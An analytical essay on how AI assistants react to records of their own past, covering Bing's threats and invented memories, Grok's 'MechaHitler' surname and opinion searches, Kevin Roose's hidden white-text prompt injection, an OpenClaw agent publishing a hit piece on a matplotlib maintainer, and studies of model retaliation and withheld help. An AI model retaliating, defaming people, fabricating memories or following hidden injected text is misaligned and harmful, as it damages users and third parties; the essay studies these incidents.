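According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #1*, Bing told a user called Adam that it always remembered him and that he was its favourite user. When Adam challenged this, Bing wrote summaries of their supposed conversations at Halloween, Veterans Day and Christmas, all before he could have had access to it. He pointed this out, but Bing continued to claim that the conversations had happened.

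An assistant's claim to remember someone is therefore almost useless as evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if it includes a specific, correct detail that the user has not typed in and that appears on a public page. The reply to von Hagen includes such a detail, but the reply to Adam does not.

A search can also turn up a false record about the assistant. In March 2023 a user asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, when Google would shut it down. Bard answered that this had already happened, citing a joke comment on the forum Hacker News. The user tweeted the answer, and a news article discussed the tweet. Bing, a rival company's assistant, then cited the article as evidence that Google had shut Bard down (Willison, 2023).

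### How Grok came to call itself Hitler

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X. After a troll account had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", a user asked Grok to pick someone from 20th-century history to handle the matter. According to PolitiFact, Grok chose Adolf Hitler, and it also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a recent update. It tried different versions of Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its account. One line said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and language of the post it was answering and reflect them in its response. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist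 ones included. On this account, Grok was copying other people's posts on 8 July and not any record of itself. The record was what it left behind.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the next day. On 13 July Riley Goodside, who is known for experiments with prompts, told the $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, to "return your surname and no other text". It replied "Hitler". He posted a screen recording of his history, which showed the same answer in five separate chats. TechIssuesToday (2025) collected similar reports, including one from a user who had asked for a first name and got "Adolf".

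Five out of five is a small sample but not a meaningless one. If Grok gave this answer with probability p and the chats were independent, the chance of getting it five times in a row was p⁵. For that chance to be at least 5 percent, p must be at least:

0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

So Goodside was probably getting the answer more than half the time that day, provided he hadn't left out any chats with other answers. But TechIssuesToday found users who had received "Smith", "4" or "none" instead, and others who got "Hitler" from the ordinary version of Grok 4.

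xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, and Willison (2025) quotes it. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 "doesn't have one so it searches the internet", the company wrote, and its searches had picked up a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it would no longer trust outside accounts of its own identity.

This is the best-supported case of an assistant that found a record of itself and took it as true. Grok 4 came out one day after the posts, too soon for them to have reached it through training, so any route other than web search is unlikely. The posts apparently came from Grok 3, the model that Grok 4 replaced. Grok 4 had never called itself MechaHitler, but the shared name was enough to connect it to the model that had.

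People posted Grok's surname answer on X, and Grok retrieved some of those posts when other users asked the same question. TechIssuesToday shows a screenshot of the reasoning Grok displays before its answer, which refers to recent X posts showing Grok 4 Heavy giving its surname as Hitler. By then, people's reports of the mistake were enough to reproduce it without the original meme.

In the days after 8 July, Grok also told users that the incident had never happened, according to The Intercept, much as Bing had told Corfield that its outburst was a hoax. A well-known page about an assistant can therefore lead it either to adopt the behaviour described or to deny it. Which it does probably depends a lot on the wording of the question, since a demand for only a surname leaves no room for a denial.

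### Grok looks up what it is supposed to think

xAI's statement of 15 July also covered a second fault. Asked for an opinion, Grok 4 sometimes looked up what its owner thought. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on 11 July at his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and demanded a one-word answer. Grok displayed two searches, one of the web for Elon Musk's stance on the conflict and one of X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. They returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports similar searches on US immigration and abortion.

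When another user asked the same question, Grok looked on X for posts from its own account about Israel and Palestine. It found no recent ones, then searched the web for its "past statements" with the query "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". After consulting 40 web pages, it answered "Palestine".

These two exchanges are more revealing than the surname. In both, Grok had no opinion to report and searched for one, and its answer depended on whose opinion it searched for. In the second, it deliberately searched for what it had said before. But in von Hagen's case, Bing had searched for a person and its own product name, and found records of its past incidentally.

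Grok responded very differently when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". It ran three web searches and two searches of X and, despite the instruction to answer in one word, produced a long reply with a table of arguments on each side. Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt and guessed that the searches for Musk's views were unintended. He suspected that Grok treated a question about "you" as a request for the opinion of xAI or Musk because it could identify itself as Grok and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, but searches for what the company or Musk might have said because it identifies itself as Grok 4 by xAI.

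### How good the evidence is

The cases differ a lot in how much an outsider can check.

| Case | Searches that users could see | Support beyond the first user's word |
|---|---|---|
| Bing and von Hagen, 14 February 2023 | "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat" | Thompson's question brought up the same tweet |
| Bing and the articles by Edwards, 13–15 February 2023 | None reported; users supplied the first article | Edwards repeated the first reaction |
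| Bing and the AP, 15 February 2023 | None reported | The AP published its own account |
| Bing and the comments by Branwen and Janus, about 16 February 2023 | Shown in screenshots, according to Branwen | Several users' screenshots |
| Grok's stance on Israel and Palestine, July 2025 | Grok's own posts and "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" | xAI confirmed the closely related searches for its own and Musk's views |
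| Grok's surname, 13 July 2025 | Posts on X about the surname answer | Many users repeated it, and xAI confirmed the cause |

xAI's confirmation of the surname case settles whether this can happen at all. A provider is well placed to know which pages its assistant retrieved. It is true that a bad search result is less embarrassing for xAI than a fault in the model, and The Decoder points out that the company has disclosed little about how it trains and controls Grok. But the reasoning that users saw on their screens agrees with xAI's account, and so do the dates.

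Microsoft offered no comparable diagnosis of the von Hagen exchange. The visible searches and the five-day-old tweet make retrieval nearly certain there anyway.

### Whether the web made Bing hostile

None of the Bing reports can separate the effect of the retrieved pages from that of the model's training, but there is good reason to think that training caused much of the hostility. Bing could be just as unpleasant to people with whom it had no recorded history. In February 2023, a user asked where the second Avatar film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and that the film had not come out. When the user disagreed, Bing said that he had been wrong, confused and rude and had not been a good user, and it offered him a button to admit his mistake.

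The chatbot had also been rude before anyone had published much about it. In his 2024 notes, Willison links to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before Bing Chat launched. The user had come across an early test version, which told them that complaining was useless and that nobody would listen. There was no news coverage of Sydney for it to retrieve at the time.

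The model was probably already prone to hostility, and the search results gave it a target. Without those results, Bing could still have lectured von Hagen about its rules, but it would not have known that he had published them. This would also explain why Thompson got a friendly reply based on the same tweet, since his question did nothing to provoke the model.

Grok 4's answer about its surname needs no such explanation, because it was wrong and offensive but not hostile to anyone. None of the Grok cases here involves treating a person worse because of an earlier dispute.

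Asking the same model the same question many times, with and without the page in its context, would separate the two causes. Microsoft could have run this test with von Hagen's tweet in an afternoon, but users couldn't control what Bing retrieved or when Microsoft changed it.

### How common it was

The reports don't help estimate how often this happens. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, called the disturbing conversations "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands" when about a million people were testing the product, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Microsoft also told the Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said it is human nature to try to break such systems. The people who posted the worst screenshots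 may often have been doing that.

Mehdi may have been right about the average tester, who had never written anything about Bing. The relevant group is the much smaller number of testers who had, and who then asked Bing about themselves. To use invented numbers, if 40 out of a million testers received a hostile reply about something they had published, the overall rate would be one in 25,000. If only 400 of the million were in the smaller group, the rate among them would be one in ten.

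Nobody outside Microsoft knows how often Bing turned hostile when it found what users had written about it. The published cases are poor evidence, because a user who looked himself up and got a polite summary of his own tweet had no reason to post it. Bing's responses varied even in these few reports: it threatened von Hagen, told Liu that it had no hard feelings, and spoke of von Hagen to Thompson with something like approval.

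## Two people with a public dispute: Kevin Roose and Scott Shambaugh

Marvin von Hagen had trouble with the same chatbot whose rules he had published. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote about Bing Chat and later got hostile answers from other companies' chatbots, at least one of which didn't exist when he wrote. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, had a dispute with an AI agent in February 2026, and the agent published an attack on him.

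### Roose and the chatbots that disliked him

On Valentine's Day 2023, Roose talked to Bing Chat for two hours, and the chatbot, in its Sydney persona, tried to break up his marriage. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he remembered the evening as a very strange first date. His original report went viral, many other publications covered it, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

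Roose returned to the subject in August 2024 with *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* in The New York Times. In passages quoted by Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, he says that for months after the Sydney story, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed oddly hostile whenever his name came up. He blamed their training, writing that they had learned from the coverage to associate his name with "the demise of a prominent chatbot", and so "they saw me as a threat". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his situation to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that keeps track of its enemies and punishes them.

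The first half of Roose's explanation is plausible, but the second half adds a motive that isn't needed to explain the evidence. Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, replied that a chatbot that says it hates Roose is only repeating the internet's most common response to his name. That is surely an exaggeration, since much of the text that contains a newspaper columnist's name must be his own bylines. But a model can pick up an unfriendly tone from unfriendly text without judging anyone to be a threat.

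The hostile tone probably didn't come from the original conversation. Sydney had wooed Roose, so a model that imitated the transcript would sound fond of him. If the hostility came from the web at all, it more likely came from what people wrote afterwards, including posts by those who liked Sydney and blamed Roose for the restrictions.

The screenshots don't show how it got into the replies. Any chatbot with a search tool could have looked up the coverage while answering, and readers had little reason to send Roose the polite answers. Some unflattering replies may also have been mistakes. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* mentions Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot accused of crimes he had covered. He is not known to have quarrelled with a chatbot. Copilot had apparently connected his name with the events described next to it,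 and a model could easily do the same to Roose, whose best-known story is about a chatbot behaving badly.

### The Llama rant

Better evidence for the training route comes from a version of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. A user asked it, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It replied with a bitter rant several paragraphs long, which ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection with Microsoft, and Meta released it more than a year after the Sydney conversation.

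Roose doesn't specify the version. The base model of Llama 3.1, which came out about a month before his column, is a likely candidate. According to Zvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Meta published its largest model both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an "Instruct" model, which was then trained further. The Instruct model would more likely have answered that it has no feelings about anybody.

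If it was a base model, the hostility probably came from its training text. A base model run on its own has no search tool, product memory or provider's system prompt, so r, m and s are all empty in the formula for a reply given earlier. That leaves the weights and the user's text, and the question names Roose without criticism. Llama 3.1's training text runs to the end of 2023, about ten months after the Sydney coverage, so it could include that coverage. Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech computer scientist, told Roose that once a model memorises a piece of web text, "it's memorialized in the language model". The argument fails if the user had connected the model to a search engine.

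The wording of the question also weakens the case. "These days" implies that whoever is answering had feelings about Roose before, and Sydney is the only famous chatbot that fits. A base model generates a plausible continuation of its prompt, and the most plausible author of an answer to this question is Sydney. If the user also put Sydney's name or a few lines in Sydney's style in the prompt, the model was even more likely to answer as Sydney.

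Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that Llama continues as Sydney once in 1,000 times after "Who is Kevin Roose?" and once in two after a question that invites Sydney to speak. Suppose also that Sydney, once present, rants about Roose 60 percent of the time:

Neutral question: 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percent

Inviting question: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30 percent

The weights are identical in both cases, but the user sees the rant 500 times as often in the second. A screenshot of one rant is therefore decent evidence that Llama's weights connect Roose with Sydney's resentment, but very weak evidence that Llama would give Roose worse help with a spreadsheet.

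### Hidden text and a prize for orphanages on the moon

Roose then tried to improve his reputation. AI experts advised him to put favourable information about himself on websites that AI systems often use as sources. According to The Decoder, he added white text on a white background to his own website, making it invisible to human visitors but readable by programs. In this text, some of which was in code, he told AI models to portray him favourably. This is a mild form of indirect prompt injection, which means steering a model through instructions hidden in material it retrieves.

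Roose also included a marker in the hidden text, a claim that he had received a Nobel Peace Prize "for building orphanages on the moon". Presumably no other page contained this claim, so an assistant that repeated it must have got it from his site, directly or through a copy.

Within days, chatbots began to praise Roose and left out the earlier negative coverage unless asked about it. ChatGPT, the only assistant The Decoder names, also repeated the claim about the prize but described it as humorous and untrue. Roose wrote that he couldn't "say for certain if it was a coincidence", although the differences felt significant to him.

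His doubt was justified. The marker makes it nearly certain that ChatGPT had read the page, and it points to search, since a few days is far too short for the page to have reached ChatGPT through training. But it doesn't show whether the page caused the praise. ChatGPT dismissed the moon orphanages as a joke, and it could also have ignored an instruction to be nice. The praise may have come from ordinary favourable pages, a change to the product or differently worded questions.

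An assistant that never mentioned the prize might also have read the page and left out an obvious joke, so the marker can't show that an assistant didn't read it. The marker was useful only until Roose's column and the articles about it printed the claim, because an assistant could then find it without visiting his website.

A better test would have been cheap. Roose could have asked one assistant the same question ten times before adding the text and ten times after. If seven of the first ten answers were hostile and only one of the second ten, chance would be a poor explanation. With 8 hostile answers among 20, the probability that no more than one would fall in the second group by luck is:

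(45 + 1,200) / 125,970 ≈ 0.01

Even then, the provider might have changed the model in the meantime. Removing the text, repeating the questions and then restoring the text would largely address this, provided the search engine indexed each change.

If the hidden text worked, it did so by changing what assistants retrieved about Roose. It couldn't have changed the weights of the Llama model somebody had already downloaded. The old coverage was also still available, and chatbots returned to it when users asked. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, had predicted this kind of manipulation, which he called "Answer Engine Optimization". He expected a long contest between people who write such text and companies that try to filter it out, as has happened with ordinary search engines.

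### An agent has its code rejected

Unlike Roose, who published an account of his dispute himself, Shambaugh found that one had already been written about his. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month, and its maintainers decide which changes to its code to accept. They were receiving so many poor AI-assisted submissions that they had begun to require that any new code involve a human who can demonstrate an understanding of the change.

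On 10 February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act on people's computers and the internet, often with little supervision. Willison (2026) notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the task was labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken him, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing the request was routine.

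By the next morning the agent had replied with a link to its own blog, where it had published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he too had submitted changes to make the code faster, and called him a hypocrite. It had also searched the internet for personal information and invented some details. According to the post, he had rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI and was trying to protect "his little fiefdom".

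In a second post, the agent listed what it had supposedly learned, including that "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior." Here an agent was writing about creating a public record of a dispute as a tactic, whereas in the earlier cases the web had become such a record more or less by accident.

The agent later apologised in the code discussion and on its blog. Gizmodo's *It's probably a bit much to say this AI agent cyberbullied* quotes it promising to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

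Gizmodo describes the post as an imitation of someone outraged by hypocrisy. Shambaugh largely agrees. He told an actuarial magazine that the agent was playing a role, and that the internet has plenty of examples of people lashing out this way (Weiss 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). But he doesn't think this makes the attack harmless, since readers see the same accusations against him by name whether or not the agent felt any anger.

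The agent's configuration included files that served as its memory between sessions, much like a product memory that the agent could edit itself, so it didn't need the web to remember the dispute. It used the web to research Shambaugh and to publish what it wrote about him.

### How far the operator directed it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent did.

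Shambaugh published much of the operator's statement in a post that AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints. By the operator's account, the agent had been told to find and fix bugs, respond to comments on its work, run a website and "blog frequently". The operator's later messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent mentioned the bad reaction, the operator told it, "you should act more professional."

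Between two denials in the statement, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is an admission, but it fits the passage only if the word "not" is missing. Both Shambaugh and The Decoder treat the passage as a denial.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's persona. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AI that tried to intimidate it, champion free speech, and not be an asshole. It contained nothing about revenge. Shambaugh found it remarkable how tame the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes much more elaborate prompts.

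OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator didn't know when two of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own persona. It had also spent time on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where it could have picked up some of its attitudes.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence against a human impostor is the account's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a long break, and the attack came 8 hours in, according to another of his posts in the AI Incident Database.

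This makes the 5 percent option look very unlikely, but it does little to distinguish between the other two, because a person could have sent one message in the eighth hour and gone to bed. Willison notes that an OpenClaw agent might well do something like this by itself, but that prompting one to do it is also trivial. The SOUL.md file the operator released matches most of a version the agent had posted, which Shambaugh sees as support for the operator's story. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the operator could also publish on the agent's blog.

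Other evidence suggests the post wasn't a planned stunt. The agent apologised and didn't attack anyone else, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. But the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable. Even if they are right, the operator had given the agent a blog and told it to respond without asking, so "autonomous" here means that nobody ordered this post.

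### Would a hiring manager's assistant side with the agent?

Shambaugh worried mainly about software finding the post, because he hoped that people who found it would ask him about it or read the original discussion. He imagined someone in human resources at his next employer asking ChatGPT to review his application, and wondered whether it would find the post, "sympathize with a fellow AI", and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

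Nobody seems to have documented a case of an employer or hiring tool holding the attack against Shambaugh. None of his four posts about the incident mentions one, and in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?* (March 2026), he still describes it as something that could happen at his next job.

The first part of the scenario, finding the post, is easy to believe. Shambaugh told WTOP that, a day after the incident, the post was on the first page of Google results for his name. An assistant that searched for him then could well have retrieved it.

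An assistant might also have believed it. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. People who read his account or the full discussion were more likely to support him. This was an informal count, and people who chose to link to the agent's blog may have agreed with it already. Still, a reader's verdict seems to depend on which page they see first, and an assistant may see only a few extracts. Checking the facts wouldn't necessarily help. Shambaugh told Weiss that the post wasn't libellous, because its false parts weren't seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He had indeed rejected a contributor for belonging to a certain class, which sounds terrible if an extract leaves out that the contributor was a program.

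There is no evidence here for the last part, the sympathy with a fellow AI, but the scenario doesn't need it. An assistant that summarised a fluent and prominent page too trustingly would do the same damage whether an AI or a person had written it.

Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his situation. Their safety filters often stopped the conversation immediately, so he learned little about which side they would have taken. He pointed out that people can run open models on their own computers without such filters.

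The closest thing to a documented effect involved a journalist. Ars Technica, whose reporting had made Bing Chat hostile toward one of its writers in 2023, published an article about the incident that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reproduces part of the editor's note in which Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. Ars Technica retracted the article. Shambaugh guessed that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocked AI readers, and made up plausible quotations instead. The quotations didn't favor the agent, since they portrayed him as a thoughtful critic of AI agents, but they added false statements about him to the public record through a respected publication.

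The block also meant that an assistant searching the web might be able to read the agent's attack but not Shambaugh's answer to it. Shambaugh tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how.

Shambaugh is now less exposed than most people would be in his position. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, and the story then spread worldwide, so a search for his name should bring up many pages that explain what happened. He thinks this has worked for now.

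### When an agent writes the record

Both men wrote for machines. Roose used text invisible to people to tell models what to say. Shambaugh wrote openly, and said he had addressed his reply to MJ Rathbun in the code discussion mostly to "future agents who crawl that page", to help them understand how to behave and contribute usefully. Nobody has reported whether a later agent read it or behaved any better. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, even after it stopped being active.

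The cases differ mainly in who wrote the first record. Roose wrote his own article and other people wrote the coverage. Chatbots trained on that text or retrieved it only afterwards. In Shambaugh's case, the AI agent he had the dispute with researched him and published its version within hours. Ordinary conversations are very rarely published, but the agent's operator had told it to blog often, so publication was already likely before the dispute began.

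Google listed the post within a day, apparently without anyone at the company deciding to. An assistant could then have retrieved it for a user who asked only about Shambaugh. Software can therefore handle every step from the dispute to the later answer, and no person has to read the accusation before it reaches someone who might act on it. Each step has happened somewhere, but nobody has reported a case in which they all happened to the same person. The Ars Technica episode came closest, but there a journalist asked an AI tool for help and failed to check what it produced.

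## Experiments on models that are shown a record of the past

Roose couldn't tell whether his hidden text had changed anything, and nobody outside Microsoft could tell how much von Hagen's tweet had contributed to Bing's hostility. To answer questions like these, a researcher could publish an account of an invented quarrel between an assistant and a user, let the assistant's search tool find it, and have that user ask for help with something unrelated, such as a cover letter. In half the runs, the account would name somebody else. If the letters were worse or the tone colder when the names matched, the account would be the cause.

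No published experiment seems to have done this, although a small one would be enough. If 5 percent of replies were poor when the names differ and 10 percent when they match, a researcher would need about 435 replies of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Existing experiments each cover one part of the process, and most involve no web search.

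### Users who change their minds

The experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. A program played an executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive discussed the decision with a model for ten rounds, standing by it in some runs, wavering in others, and coming to regret it in the rest. The executive then asked for a document that went against the whole discussion. This was an offer to reinstate Alex if the executive had stood by the decision or wavered, and an announcement ruling out Alex's return if the executive had come to regret it.

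GPT-5.5 wrote the document in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. When Yang sent the same requests without any earlier conversation to every model except Gemini, they wrote all 130 documents, so the conversation caused most of the refusals. Claude resisted both bringing Alex back and shutting Alex out, so its refusals didn't come from an opinion about Alex. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted bringing Alex back.

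In 38 of the 41 runs in which Claude withheld the document, it didn't refuse outright but asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Across all the models, 49 replies did this, and 44 of them cited the executive's own earlier statements or commitments. These replies show that a model can use what a person said earlier as a reason to withhold help that it would otherwise give at once. They are poor evidence of ill will, because a good human adviser might do the same.

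The effect went beyond refusals. Of the 197 documents the models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for. DeepSeek altered 29 of its 44, nearly always by adding an apology, self-blame or conciliatory language. Yang then tested how people react to such changes, using scripted replies instead of a live model. Sixty participants asked an assistant to cancel an investment and received a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

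A test with hostile users would also need to check for more than refusals. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) examines cases where the user is abusive but the task is harmless. It points out that an assistant that writes "I can still help when you are ready" has offered to help later without doing any more of the work.

Unlike in a web search, the history in Yang's experiment was part of the same conversation, and the model had written half of it. A model may give its own recent words much more weight than a page it has just retrieved. Yang could have tested this by showing the same ten rounds to a model as a web page about an earlier conversation. The user in the experiment had also changed course without a quarrel.

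Yang also collected complaints that users had posted online. In one, an engineering student reported that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help select electrical components for an aerospace project when the student was logged in, but gave detailed help when the student was logged out. Stored history could explain the difference, but so could chance, since the student seems to have compared only two sessions.

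### How a single defection affects later rounds

Repeated games measure retaliation more directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the standard payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

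Two well-known strategies, Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat, both start by cooperating but respond differently to a defection. Grim Trigger defects for the rest of the match once the other player defects, while Tit for Tat copies the other player's previous move. Suppose the other player defects only in round 2. The points in brackets are those of the strategy named at the top of the column.

| Round | Other player | Grim Trigger | Tit for Tat |
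|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates (3) | Cooperates (3) |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates (0) | Cooperates (0) |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects (5) | Defects (5) |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects (5) | Cooperates (3) |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects (5) | Cooperates (3) |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects (5) | Cooperates (3) |
| Total | | 23 | 17 |

The other player finishes with 8 points against Grim Trigger and 17 against Tit for Tat. Never forgiving scores well here because the other player doesn't retaliate. A model that never forgives in such a game may therefore just be playing for a high score.

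The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It did the same when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order, or replaced the points with dollars or coins. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round, which earns the most points.

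But when Akata and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again in round 3 after the same defection. By analogy, a page that reports both a user's insult and the user's apology may have a very different effect from one that reports only the insult.

GPT-4 was unusual even for its time. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments between small models from three companies and found that Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, often cooperating again after being exploited. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. In a tournament where each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated only 2.2 percent of the time, while OpenAI's model cooperated 95.7 percent of the time and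 soon died out.

### The "grudge-holders" of 2026

In a larger study of more recent models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and called three of Google's "grudge-holders". One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 83.6 percent of the time if the other player had cooperated in the previous round, and 0.3 percent of the time if the other player had defected. Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso calls a strict reciprocator, cooperated 92.8 and 4.5 percent of the time, respectively.

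These numbers can't show that a model holds a grudge. In the game above, Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat both defect in round 3, the round after the defection. They differ only in rounds 4 to 6, after the other player has gone back to cooperating. Affonso's measure of forgiveness covers only rounds like round 3, so a player that never forgives and one that forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again would both score zero. Both models also defect at least 95 percent of the time after a defection, so the difference between 0.3 and 4.5 percent is small by comparison.

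*CoopEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with models defecting against 80 to 100 percent of the players who had defected in the previous round. Immediate retaliation is therefore normal for recent models in these games. A model holds a grudge if it keeps defecting after the other player has returned to cooperation. The clearest measurement of this is still Akata and colleagues' result for GPT-4.

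*CoopEval* also found that models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history yet. More information about a player's past tended to reduce cooperation slightly. This is odd, because a good record should help. It may be because models handle long histories poorly, but the results suggest that good records, as well as bad ones, may lead to worse treatment.

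Results for one model may not hold for its successor, so an assistant that was forgiving may not be after an update. Affonso found that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Most of the strongest models played each condition only once, so their figures are rough.

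The models may also be repeating textbook strategy. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma from a description that never named the game. When the researchers changed the payoffs, GPT-4o's reasoning still included part of the familiar version, in which the defector goes free and the cooperator gets the longest sentence. A model trained on text about Tit for Tat may punish a defection because that is how people play the game.

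An assistant asked for a cover letter has no such script and no score to protect. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each model had instructions to maximise its score, so retaliation was a sensible strategy. An assistant would gain nothing by writing a worse letter for someone who was rude last week. The games are therefore much better evidence that models use a record of past conduct than that they would use it against a user.

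### Acting on a round that never took place

The models in these games are stateless, so the software writes the earlier moves into each prompt. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave models records of rounds that had never happened. A typical prompt read, "You chose Option A. Your opponent chose Option B", where A meant defecting and B cooperating. Two copies of the same model then decided whether to apologise, saw each other's messages and chose their next moves.

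The researchers ran 8,640 of these games with four models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the first experiment, Claude cooperated 76 percent of the time after a player that had exploited it apologised, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5.5, 46 percent for Gemini and 21 percent for Mistral. Without an apology, Claude cooperated 46 percent of the time. The apology may not have caused this difference, because the models chose when to apologise.

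Earlier rounds also affected how some models behaved. In some games the record included one more invented round, with a note of who had apologised after it. When Claude was told that it had just exploited the other player, it apologised about 70 percent of the time if both players had apologised after the earlier round, and 23 percent of the time if only Claude had. For Gemini, the record of earlier apologies made no clear difference.

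An invented record can therefore influence a model's next decision, and a forged screenshot might do the same. However, the prompt presented the record as fact and gave no other information about the other player. A web search usually returns several pages, some of which may contradict each other, and the assistant has to work out whether any of them is about the user.

Polite words did not reliably predict behaviour. With no earlier round on record, Mistral and the other player both apologised in all 30 trials in which the other player had supposedly exploited Mistral, and then both defected. A test of how an assistant treats someone after a dispute should therefore score its help and its tone separately.

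A second experiment let players give up some of their advantage as compensation. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of the 30 trials in which it had supposedly exploited the other player, and both players cooperated afterwards in all 29. Mistral offered it in all 30, but the exploited player cooperated in only one.

### What stored history does to an assistant's answers

Studies of product memory are closer to ordinary use than studies of games are, and they most often report a bias in the user's favour. Researchers at MIT collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. MIT News reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that this context made four of the five models studied more agreeable, and that a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect.

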